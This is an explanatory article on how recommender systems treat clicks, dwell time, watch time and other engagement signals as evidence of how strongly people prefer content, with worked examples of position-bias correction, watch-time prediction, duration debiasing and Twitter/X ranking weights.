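# Engagement and Time Spent as Measures of How Strongly People Prefer Content

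## What recommender systems read from behaviour, and what that assumes

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items a person sees on an online service, such as videos, posts, songs, products or other people's accounts. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) gives the Facebook News Feed, the Twitter timeline, Google News and the YouTube homepage as examples. On most of these pages people don't type in what they want, so the software estimates it, mainly from what people did with earlier items. If someone watches a video to the end, the system treats that as a sign they liked it. Twenty minutes of watching usually counts as a stronger sign than two.

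### The recommendation loop

Most large platforms build their recommenders on a similar plan. Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, set it out from the experience of people who work on such systems, and Moehring, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Better Feeds*, describe nearly the same stages for policymakers. With the learning step included, it runs like this:

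1. The platform removes items that break its rules. A fast, crude filter then cuts the rest, which may run to billions of items, down to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates that might suit this person.
2. Machine-learning models predict what the person would do with each candidate: the probability of a click, a like or a reply, or the number of seconds they would watch.
3. A formula combines the predictions into one number per item, the ranking score. Usually it is a weighted sum.
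4. The system sorts the candidates by score. Many systems then adjust the list as a whole, for example to avoid five posts in a row from the same source.
5. The service logs what the person does with the items on the screen.
6. Engineers retrain the models on those logs, and the next round of predictions starts from there.

*Facebook Reels AI system*, a public description that Meta updated in June 2026, explains how a current recommender system works. The system gathers short videos from accounts the person follows and videos similar to ones they recently interacted with, uses a lightweight model to cut them to roughly 10 to 100, then makes its predictions and sorts the videos by score. Meta lists ten of the most important predictions. Seven concern whether the person will open a video, how long they will watch, or whether they will go on to more. One concerns likes, and two concern the chance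 that the person will hide the video or ask for less like it.

Some companies have begun to replace this chain of stages with large generative models. *TGR* (2026) describes replacing the stages one at a time, with each new model behind the existing safety and business filters. *Gryphon-v2* (2026) describes a larger change at Yandex Music, where a single model replaced more than 15 candidate generators, a pre-ranker and a final ranker. In an A/B test, which gives randomly chosen users different versions of a service, the number of active users rose by 1.41%. This changes the system's structure more than how it infers preferences from behaviour, though. *Gryphon-v2* learns to rank only from the scores of a separate "teacher" ranker, so any error in how the teacher interprets behaviour can pass into the new model.

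Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, describes the process as a loop from behaviour to data to algorithm to exposure and back to behaviour. The logs therefore contain people's responses only to what the system showed them, with no record of how they would have responded to anything else.

### What the logs contain

Engagement means any logged action on an item, such as a click, like, reply, share or time spent. The two most important measures of time are dwell time, which is how long an item stays open or on the screen, and watch time, which is how many seconds of a video a person plays. Stray and colleagues define engagement more carefully, as behaviour in the normal course of using a platform that people think correlates with value to the user, the platform or others with a stake. Under this definition, behaviour can count as engagement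 without benefiting the user. For example, an extra hour of viewing gives an advertising business more to sell whether or not the viewer enjoyed it.

Researchers distinguish explicit feedback, a rating or answer that a person gives on purpose, from implicit feedback, behaviour that the system treats as a sign of preference. Implicit feedback is plentiful but noisy. *Intelligent Algorithm Selection for Recommender Systems* (2025) notes that a click may be an accident, a purchase may be a gift, and a person who never touched an item may never have seen it. Because of this last problem, implicit data contains few signs of dislike as clear as a one-star rating.

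The line between explicit and implicit feedback is somewhat blurry. *Intelligent Algorithm Selection for Recommender Systems* classes the "like" button as explicit feedback, yet Moehring and colleagues give liking a video without watching most of it as an example of impulsive behaviour. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) points out that people now deliberately change their ordinary behaviour to steer their feeds. A user who lingers on a gardening post to get more like it is giving an instruction, even if the log records only how long she stayed.

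Recommender systems of the early 1990s relied heavily on ratings, according to *Sequence-aware item recommendations for multiply repeated user-item interactions* (2023). But most people don't bother to rate things, and asking for a rating after every purchase would annoy customers. Logged behaviour is far more plentiful, covers people who never rate anything, and requires no effort from the user. *Improving Recommender Systems Beyond the Algorithm* (2018) credits it with driving much of the progress in systems that learn over time. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, report two further arguments from the research literature: behaviour avoids the ambiguity of rating scales, on which one person's four stars may be another's three, and it reflects what people do instead of what they say. YouTube's change from clicks to watch time, around 2012, was part of the same shift towards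 using behaviour.

Some work on implicit feedback makes only limited claims about what behavioural data show. *Recommendation systems* (2011), for example, distinguishes numbers drawn from behaviour, which indicate confidence, from ratings, which indicate preference. If a household has watched a series twelve times, we can be fairly sure that somebody there likes it, but not that they like it twelve times as much as a film they watched once. They may well like the film more. Using minutes to measure *how much* people like something is a further assumption that needs its own defence.

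### Revealed preference, stated preference and reflective value

Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which they infer from what a person does, from stated preferences, which the person reports when asked. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice alone, without reference to mental states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) notes that most economists have not gone that far.

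Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How are Preferences Revealed?*, distinguish revealed preferences from normative ones, which represent a person's actual interests. They name five conditions that tend to make the two differ: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, third-party marketing, and choices whose benefits and drawbacks come at different times. Passive choice had a large effect on retirement saving at four companies. When employees had to sign up for the savings plan, between 25% and 43% had joined six months after being hired. When they were enrolled unless they objected, between 86% and 96% had. The enrolment method is unlikely to have changed the workers' actual interests. A video that starts automatically when the previous one ends creates a similar passive choice.

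Beshears and colleagues propose to keep using behaviour as evidence of preferences while modelling the errors in it. A child who picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla, for example, shows a preference for chocolate.

For media, the closest thing to a normative preference is reflective value, meaning how much a person values an item after thinking about it rather than while using it. Moehring and colleagues use the related term "long-term user value" for outcomes that fit people's deliberative, forward-looking preferences. A survey answer may be closer to reflective value than a click is, but it is only a self-report, and people can answer surveys carelessly too.

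Companies also care about retention, which is whether users come back, measured for example by the share who return the next day. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which grew out of a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, treats retention as a measure of the active choice to use a service. It describes A/B tests of one to two weeks that inform whether to launch a feature, and longer comparisons, typically of 6 to 12 months, with a "holdout" group of users who do not get the new features.

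The same paper distinguishes four levels at which a platform can "maximise" something: its company-wide goals, the long holdout comparison, the short launch test, and the formula that scores single items. The formula may rank by predicted clicks while managers judge it by how many people return. The objection that "platforms maximise engagement" could therefore be right about the formula and wrong about the company, or the reverse.

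### Order and strength

Preference strength is how much more a person values one thing than another. Picking A over B shows that she ranks A higher, but not how much more she values it.

Economists have argued for more than a century about whether anyone can measure how strongly people prefer one thing to another. Earlier writers assumed that people seek pleasure and that pleasure comes in amounts. Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure those amounts accurately, and that social scientists should study only the order in which people rank their options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, found a formal way to reintroduce magnitudes.

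Their method uses gambles. Suppose a woman prefers a concert to a film and a film to staying at home. We offer her either the film for certain or a lottery that gives her the concert with probability *p* and an evening at home otherwise. If we set the value of home at 0 and the concert at 1, the film's value is the *p* at which she is indifferent between the two offers. A value of 0.9 means the film is nearly as good as the concert, and 0.2 means it is only slightly better than staying at home, but her choices among the three evenings would be the same in both cases if no lottery were involved.

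A recommender needs to know how strongly people prefer one outcome to another because it works with probabilities. Suppose the top slot can go to a documentary with a one-in-ten chance of delighting a viewer or to a clip with a six-in-ten chance of mildly amusing her. She prefers delight to mild amusement, but which item belongs on top depends on how much more she values it. If delight is worth ten times as much, the documentary should go first, because its expected value is 0.1 × 10 = 1 and the clip's is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. If delight is worth only three times as much, the documentary's expected value is 0.3 and the clip should go first.

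Counting users or choices gives a small gain the same weight as a large one, which is a problem whenever one system serves many interests. A new recommendation formula might please nine users in ten very slightly and spoil the service for the tenth, and a count of users would still favour it. A single screen may also have to divide its space between one person's interest in local news and her interest in football, and a count of her choices doesn't show how much she cares about each.

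### Why time looks like a measure of strength

Time spent seems to indicate how strongly a person prefers an item, which a choice alone does not, because time is scarce and can be measured. A person who spends a minute on one item gives up the chance to spend it on anything else.

Suppose a person's best alternative would give her value *w* per minute. If she knows what she is getting and chooses freely, she stays until the next minute would be worth less than *w*. After *t* minutes, the item has therefore given her at least *w* × *t*, a minimum that grows in proportion to the time she spends.

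However, time spent indicates only the minimum value a person places on something. A two-minute message with good news from a hospital can be worth more than an evening of television, and timing both accurately would not show this. Even under ideal conditions, time works better for comparing similar items than for comparing items of every kind.

Practitioners still have some reason to favour time spent. Participants in the workshop behind the paper by Cunningham and colleagues reported that data on how long someone stayed with an item tend to be more valuable for long-term user retention than data on whether they saw it. Moehring and colleagues class long watch time as a deliberate and effortful signal, along with long comments and completed surveys, but in the same table they class watch time and dwell time as ambiguous. Both classifications seem right, because a long stay takes up the user's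 time but the log does not record why she stayed.

To get from minutes in a log to strength of preference, one has to assume five things.

1. *The action expresses approval.* A woman finds a neighbour's post complaining about her parking and spends ten minutes on a furious reply. The log now holds a long stay and a comment, and she would rather the post did not exist. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, use the angry reply as an example of engagement without value. They also expect some actions to be better evidence than others, a like better than a click for instance.

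2. *The number is not an artefact of the item's length or position.* A man gives up on a forty-minute lecture after four minutes, bored, and then watches a thirty-second joke twice, delighted. The lecture gets four minutes in the log and the joke gets one. An item at the top of the page can collect extra time in a similar way, just because people meet it first.

3. *The person would endorse the time on reflection.* Someone opens an app in bed to check one message, puts the phone down at half past midnight and wishes she had slept. Nobody forced her to swipe. Some economists model such an evening as a contest between an impulsive motive and a considered one, and the log adds the minutes from both together.

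4. *A minute costs different people the same.* A retired man with an empty afternoon watches an hour of video, and so does a nurse who gives up an hour's sleep for it. In the notation above their *w* differs, perhaps enormously, but the log shows sixty minutes for each. Reading speed can cause a related error: Stray and colleagues note that if older people read more slowly, dwell time will overstate their satisfaction.

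5. *The system did not produce the behaviour.* In December a father looks up three videos on how to roast a goose. His feed fills with cooking, he watches some of it because it is there, and by January the models score him as a keen cook. Part of what they have learned about him is the result of their own earlier recommendations.

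## From a click or a minute watched to a score for one item

Before a system can rank items by behaviour, someone has to decide how to turn a logged action into a number. The simplest rule counts clicks. Engineers developed most of the later rules to correct an earlier one that rewarded something other than interest, such as a place at the top of the page or a long running time.

### Clicks and the place on the page

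An item's click-through rate is the number of clicks it gets divided by the number of times it appears on a screen. A headline that appears 1,000 times and gets 50 clicks has a rate of 5%. But people tend to click on whatever is near the top, which is called position bias.

In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) tracked the eye movements of students who used Google to answer questions. The students looked at the first and second results about equally often but clicked on the first much more. To test whether this was because Google had put the better result first, the researchers swapped the top two for some students without telling them. Those students still clicked more on whichever result was on top. Other students, who got the results in reverse order, looked further down the list but clicked on results that were less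 relevant on average, so a click also depends on the quality of the items around it.

The researchers concluded that clicks are more reliable as comparisons than as absolute judgements. If someone skips the first two results and clicks the third, she has probably seen all three and thought the third most promising. Such comparisons agreed reasonably well with ratings from human judges. They show which result looked better, but not by how much.

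A recommender needs a score for each item, so engineers usually try to correct the click-through rate for the item's position. A common model assumes that a person clicks only if she looks at the slot and then finds the item attractive enough to open. Suppose 90% of visitors look at the top slot and 30% look at the fifth. An item with a 9% click-through rate in the top slot attracted one in ten of the people who saw it. An item with a 6% rate in the fifth slot attracted one in five, so it is more attractive.

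A platform can estimate how much each slot matters by shuffling the order for a small group of users, because any average difference between slots then comes from the slots themselves. In *Recommending What Video to Watch Next*, Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2019) at YouTube instead trained a small side model on each video's position and added its output to the main prediction during training, then left position out when ranking new videos.

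Even after a perfect correction for position, a click reflects a judgement the person made from a title and a picture, before seeing the item.

### Clickbait and the satisfied click

Clickbait exploits that gap with a title or picture that promises more than the item delivers. YouTube had this problem early on. According to Business Insider, the team that Cristos Goodrow took over in early 2011 put video views above everything else and set a machine-learning system to maximise clicks. Views surged, but users often hopped quickly from one video to the next instead of spending time on long ones, partly because the recommendations were poor.

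A simple fix is to count a click only if the person stays for some minimum time. Researchers in web search call this a satisfied click, and 30 seconds is a common threshold. Video and content platforms have long used a similar measure called long-CTR. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a click-through rate that includes only clicks leading to sustained use.

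This rule removes the worst clickbait and takes almost no effort to apply, but it misjudges some ordinary visits. Someone who finds a shop's opening hours in four seconds counts as dissatisfied, while someone who spends a minute searching a page for an answer it doesn't contain counts as satisfied. Because the rule has only two outcomes, it also gives a stay of 31 seconds the same credit as a stay of 31 minutes, and so discards whatever the extra time might have shown about the strength of the person's preference.

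### Dwell time against what is normal

The next step is to use the length of the stay itself. *Beyond Clicks* (Yi, Hong and colleagues, 2014) describes doing this for the stream of items on Yahoo's home page. They found that raw seconds were not comparable across settings. People spent less time per article on phones and tablets than on desktop computers, and articles, slideshows and videos each had their own typical pattern of viewing times.

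Their solution was to measure each stay against others of the same kind. Dwell times have a long tail, with many short stays and a few very long ones, but their logarithms follow roughly a bell curve. For a stay of *t* seconds, the researchers therefore computed

*z* = (log *t* − *μ*) / *σ*,

where *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of log dwell time for that type of content on that type of device. A *z* of 0 is a typical stay, and a *z* of 1 is one standard deviation longer. They then converted *z* back into the number of seconds that would be equally unusual for an article.

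Suppose readers spend 60 seconds on a typical article on a desktop and 30 seconds on a phone, with the same spread on the log scale. A 60-second visit on a phone is then twice the typical length, so it counts as much as a 120-second visit on a desktop.

This normalisation assumes that phone and desktop readers are equally interested on average. If people read on their phones mostly to kill time, and care less about what they read there, it removes a real difference in interest along with the spurious one. It also cannot distinguish absorbed readers from confused ones, because someone who reads a badly written paragraph three times will still have a long stay after normalisation.

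### Repeated use as confidence

Hu, Koren and Volinsky (2008), in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, declined to treat the amount of use as strength of preference at all. Their data came from television viewing. They wrote *r* for the number of times a household had watched a programme, with fractions for partial viewing, and split it into two quantities:

- a preference *p*, which is 1 if *r* is greater than 0 and 0 otherwise;
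- a confidence *c* = 1 + *αr*, where *α* is a constant that the engineer chooses. A value of 40 worked well on their data.

The model gives each household a list of numbers *x* and each programme a list *y*, and multiplies the two lists together to predict *p*. Training looks for the lists that minimise the sum of

*c* × (*p* − *x*·*y*)²

over every pair of household and programme, plus a penalty that discourages extreme values.

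The earlier household watched one series twelve times and one film once, so both have *p* = 1. The series has a confidence of 1 + 40 × 12 = 481 and the film has 41, while a programme the household never watched has *p* = 0 and a confidence of 1. If the model predicted 0.5 for all three, the weighted squared error would be about 120 for the series, 10 for the film and 0.25 for the unwatched programme. Training therefore gives the most weight to predicting the series correctly. But the series and the film still have the same target of 1, and further watching would not raise it.

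Repeated viewing raises confidence that the household likes a programme, because a guest might have chosen it once but probably not twelve times. A count of zero gets little weight, since the household may never have come across the programme. The count is a poor guide to how strongly the household likes a programme because it depends on opportunity. A weekly series offers many chances to watch, while most people see even a favourite film only once or twice.

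The separation is less clean once the system ranks programmes by the predicted *p*, because the heavy weights pull predictions for often-watched programmes, and for others like them, closer to 1. The gap between a programme that scores 0.95 and one that scores 0.6 mostly reflects the model's confidence that the household likes them at all, although it looks like a difference in how much the household likes them.

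### YouTube's change of 2012

YouTube, by contrast, began to use watch time as its main signal. In March 2012, its *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012) told creators that the existing system chose videos by how many clicks they received. The company compared this to recommending a television show because many people had briefly flipped past it. From the following week, it would give more prominence to time watched, while still using clicks.

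A second post that year, *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, gave the reasons. The earlier system had rewarded videos that attracted clicks over videos that kept people watching. When people watch more, YouTube wrote, it "signals to us that they're happier with the content they've found" and creates more opportunities for revenue. Later in 2012, YouTube began to rank search results by time watched too, Adweek reported in *YouTube Puts More Focus On Time Watched Over Views*.

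In the second post, YouTube also said it wanted suggestions that increased viewing "not only on the next view, but also successive views thereafter." A video would therefore earn credit for what people watched after it, so a dull clip that led to a long session could score higher than a good one that left the viewer content to stop. Some creators had already shortened their videos to raise the share that viewers completed, and others had lengthened theirs to collect more minutes. YouTube warned both groups that these tactics might not work.

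YouTube reported that the change produced less clicking and an immediate rise in viewing time. These results are weak evidence that people were happier, because the company had set the system to increase viewing time. Gamba and colleagues find two explanations for the change in the research literature and in YouTube's own statements: that watch time was a better sign of quality than clicks, and that it converted more directly into advertising. Both may be true, and the researchers consider it unresolved whether watch time measures satisfaction better or favours videos that people keep watching but don't value afterwards.

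RedShark News reports that YouTube's public view counts will include views in every format from the first frame, with no minimum watch time. These counts measure exposure and carry almost no information about preference.

### How a click model predicts seconds

To rank videos by watch time, a system has to predict how long a person would watch videos they haven't opened. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington et al., 2016) describes the system YouTube built for this. Its prediction method, weighted logistic regression, became an industry standard.

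Logistic regression predicts a yes-or-no outcome, here whether a person clicks on a video that appears on her screen. The prediction can be expressed as odds, the probability of yes divided by the probability of no. When training the model, YouTube's engineers weighted each showing that led to a click by the number of seconds watched, and gave each showing without a click a weight of 1. The resulting odds are close to the expected watch time. Zhan, Pei and colleagues (2022) explain why in *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation*.

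Take *N* showings that look identical to the model. Of these, *k* led to clicks, and the people who clicked watched for a total of *S* seconds. The model has to give all *N* showings the same probability *p*. Training chooses the *p* that maximises

*S* × log *p* + (*N* − *k*) × log(1 − *p*).

Setting the derivative to zero gives *S*/*p* = (*N* − *k*)/(1 − *p*), which rearranges to

*p* / (1 − *p*) = *S* / (*N* − *k*).

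The left side is the odds. On the right, divide the top and the bottom by *N*. The top becomes *S*/*N*, the average number of seconds per showing, which is the expected watch time *E*. The bottom becomes 1 − *k*/*N*, or one minus the click-through rate *P*. So

odds = *E* / (1 − *P*).

When few people click, 1 − *P* is nearly 1 and the odds nearly equal *E*. Zhan and colleagues put the click-through rate in this setting at around 0.01, so the odds are about 1% higher than *E*.

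For example, a documentary and a clickbait video are each shown 1,000 times. The documentary gets 20 clicks, each followed by 300 seconds of watching, and the clickbait video gets 100 clicks of 30 seconds each. Ranking by clicks puts the clickbait video first, with five times as many. Under the weighted regression, the documentary ranks first, with odds of 6,000/980 = 6.1 against 3,000/900 = 3.3 for the clickbait video. These odds are close to the true average watch times of 6 and 3 seconds per showing.

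The approximation slightly favours videos with more clicks, which can change the order when expected watch times are close. If the 100 people had watched for 56 seconds each, the second video's expected watch time would be 5.6 seconds, still below the documentary's 6. But its odds would be 5,600/900 = 6.2, so it would rank first.

The approximation fails for full-screen feeds. On Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, each recommended video fills the screen, so there is no click to predict. Zhan and colleagues adapted the method by counting a showing as a "yes" if its watch time exceeded the 60th percentile. About 40% of showings then count as a "yes", so the odds have to be multiplied by 1 − *P* to recover the expected time. The adapted version put pairs of videos in the right order 69.4% of the time, against 68.4% for a model that predicted seconds directly, but its average error in predicting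 watch time was more than twice as large.

Expected watch time multiplies a probability by a value, as in the earlier calculation with the documentary and the amusing clip, but it uses seconds watched as the value. Ranking by this score therefore treats 300 seconds of viewing as exactly ten times as good as 30. Nothing in the derivation supports that assumption about strength of preference.

### Longer videos collect more seconds

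A person can watch a one-minute clip for at most about a minute, unless she replays it. Watch time therefore tends to rise with the length of a video, regardless of how much people like it. This distortion is called duration bias. Zhan and colleagues found this pattern in more than 20 billion records from the app Kuaishou. They also found that the app's recommendations shifted towards longer videos over 11 months, which they attribute to the goal of maximising watch time.

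Dividing watch time by video length to correct the bias toward long videos creates a bias toward short ones, which are easier to finish. Suppose a viewer watches 45 seconds of a 60-second clip and 90 seconds of a 600-second video. Suppose also that 45 seconds is typical for clips of about a minute, but 90 seconds is longer than 70% of views of ten-minute videos, because most people abandon them early.

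| Measure | 60-second clip | 600-second video | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds watched | 45 | 90 | Long video |
| Share completed | 75% | 15% | Clip |
| Rank among views of videos of similar length | 50th percentile | 70th percentile | Long video |

The last row depends on how long other people watch. If viewers of ten-minute videos usually stayed for three minutes, 90 seconds might fall at the 30th percentile, and the clip would score higher even though this viewer's behaviour hadn't changed.

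One way to avoid the choice is to score the same watch in several ways. *Leveraging Watch-time Feedback for Short-Video Recommendations* (2023) criticises methods that reduce watch time to whether the person finished the video, and proposes training one model on several labels at once, all derived from watch time.

#### Quantile correction

Zhan and colleagues use ranks among videos of similar length, but only as an intermediate step. They distinguish two effects of duration. Longer videos naturally receive longer watches, and a forecast of watch time should include this. Duration also affects which videos the system shows and therefore which examples dominate its training data, and this is the effect they want to remove. Their method has four steps:

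1. Sort the training data by video length and split it into groups of equal size.
2. Within each group, replace every watch time with its percentile.
3. Train one model on all the groups to predict the percentile, with the video's length among its inputs.
4. For a new video, predict the percentile and convert it back into seconds using the distribution for that video's group.

More groups make the comparison fairer but leave fewer examples in each. In tests on about 1.3 billion records, accuracy peaked at around 30 groups. The method put about 71% of pairs in the right order, compared with 68% for predicting seconds directly.

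The team then ran a 24-hour A/B test on Kuaishou, with more than 15 million users in each arm. Total watch time was 0.746% higher than with direct prediction. The researchers considered this a large gain because new algorithms typically add around 0.1%. Likes, follows, shares and comments showed no statistically significant change. For shares, only a change of more than about 1.2% would have been significant, so the test could easily have missed a small benefit or harm.

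These results show that the method predicts watch time better. They are much weaker evidence that it measures preference better, because the fourth step means the system still ranks videos by predicted seconds. In the example above, the long video ranks first with 90 seconds, and the clip's score can hardly exceed 60 even for a viewer who loves it. The correction stops long videos from dominating the training, but the ranking still counts a minute of watching the same whatever the video's length.

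#### Counterfactual watch time

Another approach is to estimate how long the person would have watched if the video had not ended. If two people finish the same 60-second clip, the log records 60 seconds for both, even if one was about to leave and the other would have watched for five minutes. *Mend the Measurement Gap* (Chang, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) explains that this approach treats observed watch time as a hidden "counterfactual" watch time cut short by the video's duration.

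Statisticians face a similar problem with any measurement that has a ceiling, such as incomes in a survey whose top box reads "over £100,000". They can estimate the values above the ceiling only by assuming something about how those values are distributed. That assumption is harder to check for watch time, because the longer version of the video does not exist. For some videos the estimate may not mean much either, since a viewer can value a good joke highly without wanting it to be any longer.

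### Viewers compared with their own habits

Some people swipe away from most videos within seconds, while others let nearly everything play. Twenty seconds of watching by the first kind of viewer may indicate more interest than a minute by the second. Correcting only for video length does not remove this difference.

*Relative Advantage Debiasing for Watch-Time Prediction in Short-Video Recommendation* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2025), a paper from TikTok's developer, ByteDance, converts each watch time into two percentiles. The first ranks it among all viewers' watch times for the same video. The second ranks it among the same person's watch times for videos of similar length. To combine them, the researchers convert each percentile into a position on a bell curve, add the two positions, divide by √2 and convert the result back into a percentile.

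Suppose a woman watches a cooking video for longer than 60% of its viewers did, and for longer than she watches 80% of videos of that length. On a bell curve, these percentiles are 0.25 and 0.84 standard deviations above the mean. Their sum divided by √2 is 0.77, which corresponds to the 78th percentile. If both percentiles were 80, the combined score would be about 88, because the formula treats the two comparisons as separate pieces of evidence that reinforce each other.

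In a public dataset from Kuaishou with about 1.4 million interactions, the method's average error in predicting watch time was about 18, compared with nearly 20 for quantile correction by duration. Liu and colleagues also tested it live on a large short-video platform. The combined version raised watch time by 0.32%, completed plays by 1.11%, and the number of days people used the service by 0.029%. It lowered skips by 0.86%. These live results are all engagement measures, so they do not independently show that people preferred the videos they got.

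Another drawback of percentiles is that they average one half within any comparison group, a property that the researchers prove and count as an advantage. A person who loves nearly everything in her feed therefore has the same average score as a person who is bored by nearly all of it. The same holds for videos. If a gifted teacher's lecture holds almost everyone to the end and a rambling one loses almost everyone, the viewers of each still average one half in the first comparison. Liu and colleagues list a video's creator and popularity among the confounding factors to remove, but both may partly result from quality. Comparing a viewing with the viewer's own history can restore some of that information, but neither percentile preserves the sizes of the differences, which are necessary for measuring strength of preference.

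#### A baseline for each kind of behaviour

In September 2026, Chang and colleagues extended the idea beyond watch time on YouTube Shorts. They observe that the same behaviour can come from enjoyment, passive viewing or inattention. Their model has two parts. The first is a baseline that predicts each signal, such as watch time, completion, likes and dislikes, using only the video's duration, the user's general tendencies and the context of the session. It has no information about how well the video suits the user. The second part models whatever the baseline leaves unexplained.

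That second part must summarise its findings in three numbers: one for consumption, one for how actively the person responds, and one for whether the response is positive or negative. In the researchers' example, three people watch a video to the end, so their consumption is identical, but one scrolls on, one presses "like" and one presses "dislike".

The live system calculates its score from the consumption number and the positive-or-negative number. It leaves out the number for active response, because a tendency to react is not evidence of preference unless it is clear whether the reaction is positive or negative. The section "How several signals are weighed against each other" discusses how to combine such numbers.

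The baseline's prediction of watch time rose with the length of the video, while the consumption number stayed roughly flat, which suggests that the correction for duration worked. But the consumption number was also about the same for videos that people liked and videos that they disliked. The positive-or-negative number differed by 1.7 to 2.0 standard deviations between liked videos and videos with explicit negative feedback. Among people who press either button, then, even a carefully corrected measure of consumption is a poor indicator of whether they approved, though these people may not be typical viewers.

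Likes also needed a baseline. On an accuracy scale where higher is better, the baseline alone scored 0.186 for predicting likes, the second part alone scored 0.072, and the two together scored 0.319. Some people press "like" often and others almost never, so a like is easier to interpret once the model accounts for the person's habits.

In a 14-day A/B test, the new model raised what the researchers call YouTube's "primary viewer enjoyment metric" by 2.67%, without significantly worsening the measures the company uses as safeguards. This gain is larger than the others described here, and the metric is apparently closer to the right target. However, the paper does not define the metric, so it is hard to know how much it depends on survey answers and how much on engagement.

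### Seconds without interest

All of these corrections adjust for circumstances that the log records, such as position, device, duration and the person's past behaviour. The log has no separate entry for confusion, inattention or a video left running.

Confusion is the easiest of the three to model, at least in part. A viewer needs a few seconds to work out what a video is about, and those seconds are logged as watch time even if she then leaves. In *Uncovering User Interest from Biased and Noised Watch Time in Video Recommendation*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) try to separate this time from the time that reflects interest. They do this statistically, across many views, so we can't use their method to tell whether a particular person spent her first eight seconds enjoying the video or puzzling over it.

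Sometimes people keep watching after they have realised that they aren't interested. Zou and colleagues call this "tolerance". Their two surveys, of 6,644 and 3,864 people, described concrete situations instead of asking about tolerance by name. Respondents reported it as a recurring source of wasted time and frustration. In data from shopping and short-video services, people who showed more signs of tolerance, such as clicking without buying or watching only superficially, were less active. This is a correlation, and people who are already losing interest in a service might well browse it more superficially.

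The experiment, run on a video platform with millions of users, is more persuasive. Zou and colleagues relabelled signs of tolerance, previously treated as ordinary evidence of interest, as weak positive or negative signals. The share of users who came back the next day rose by up to 0.67%, so the recommender had evidently been learning the wrong thing from at least some of those views. But the method still infers tolerance from behaviour, so it will miss a person who watches all of a video she dislikes.

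A video left running is a worse problem for all these measures. If someone starts a ten-minute video and leaves it playing while she answers the door, the log records 600 seconds and 100% completion. That watch time ranks near the top both among the video's viewers and in her own history, so comparing it with either makes the error look like strong interest, and a satisfied-click rule also accepts it.

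Hu, Koren and Volinsky had already met this problem with televisions that stayed on one channel all evening. They reduced the value of each programme according to how many had played since the last channel change, so the third in a row counted for half and the fifth for about 2%. This removed a lot of the viewing recorded when nobody was watching, but it also removed evenings when a family stayed on one channel because they liked all five programmes.

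## How several signals are weighed against each other

A feed has to put everything in a single order, so engineers have to decide how many seconds are worth a like and how many likes are worth a reply, no matter how carefully they have corrected each signal. For example, they have to weigh a video that one person watches to the end without pressing anything against a post that another person leaves after five seconds but sends to a friend.

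### The ranking score

Most platforms use a weighted sum. For one person and one item,

score = *w*₁*P*₁ + *w*₂*P*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*P*ₙ,

where each *P* is the predicted probability that this person will take a certain action on this item, and each *w* is the weight the company gives that action. Actions such as reporting a post have negative weights. For time, the prediction is a number of seconds and the weight is a value per second.

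Doubling every weight would leave the order of posts unchanged, so only the ratios between weights matter. If a reply has a weight of 10 and a like has a weight of 1, an extra percentage point in the chance of a reply raises a post's score as much as ten extra points in the chance of a like. If the weights are read as a measure of preference, a reply reveals ten times as much value as a like.

The score equals the item's expected value to the person only if each weight matches the average value that its action reveals, and if that value stays the same whatever else the person did. Often it changes. Someone who comments on a friend's post without liking it may be furious, but the sum gives that comment the same credit as one from someone who also liked the post and is probably pleased. Engineers could add a separate term for a comment combined with a like, but doing this for every pair of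 ten actions would take 45 terms.

### Twitter's weights of 2023

In March 2023 Twitter, now called X, published part of its recommendation code. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, reported the weights in an accompanying note: a like was worth half a retweet, and a reply was worth 27 retweets. Twitter later changed the weights to 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet and 13.5 for a reply, according to Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*. This reduced the weight of a reply from 54 likes to 27, though replies had probably not suddenly begun to reveal half as much about the people who wrote them.

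Suppose the model makes these predictions about one user and two posts:

| Predicted action | Photo of an owl | Provocative claim |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 20% | 2% |
| Retweet | 1% | 1% |
| Reply | 0.5% | 3% |

Under the revised weights, the photo scores 0.5 × 0.20 + 1 × 0.01 + 13.5 × 0.005 = 0.178. The claim scores 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.405 = 0.425 and ranks first, even though the user is ten times as likely to like the photo. Nearly all of the claim's score comes from replies, and the formula doesn't distinguish friendly replies from hostile ones. The difference matters on this platform because users often reply to posts that conflict with their values, according to a 2026 study described in NDTV's *Social Media Algorithms May Show Users Content That Goes Against Their Beliefs*.

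Twitter's list also had a weight of −74 for negative feedback, such as muting the author or asking to see less. If the model gave the claim a 0.5% chance of provoking such feedback, its score would drop by 0.37 to 0.055, well below the photo's. So the formula can demote a post that annoys people, but only if they tend to give negative feedback rather than argue in the replies, which raises the post's score.

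### X's weights in 2026

X published a much fuller version of its code on 13 August 2026, including the weights in use. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a report on a Russian technology news site, lists these weights. The table shows how many likes each one is equivalent to, and does the same for Twitter's revised 2023 weights.

| Action | Twitter, 2023 | X, August 2026 |
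|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 1 |
| Repost | 2 | 2 |
| Follow the author | no figure | 8 |
| Reply | 27 | 10 |
| Copy the link to share it | no figure | 40 |
| "Not interested" | no figure | −86 |
| Report | −738 | −468 |

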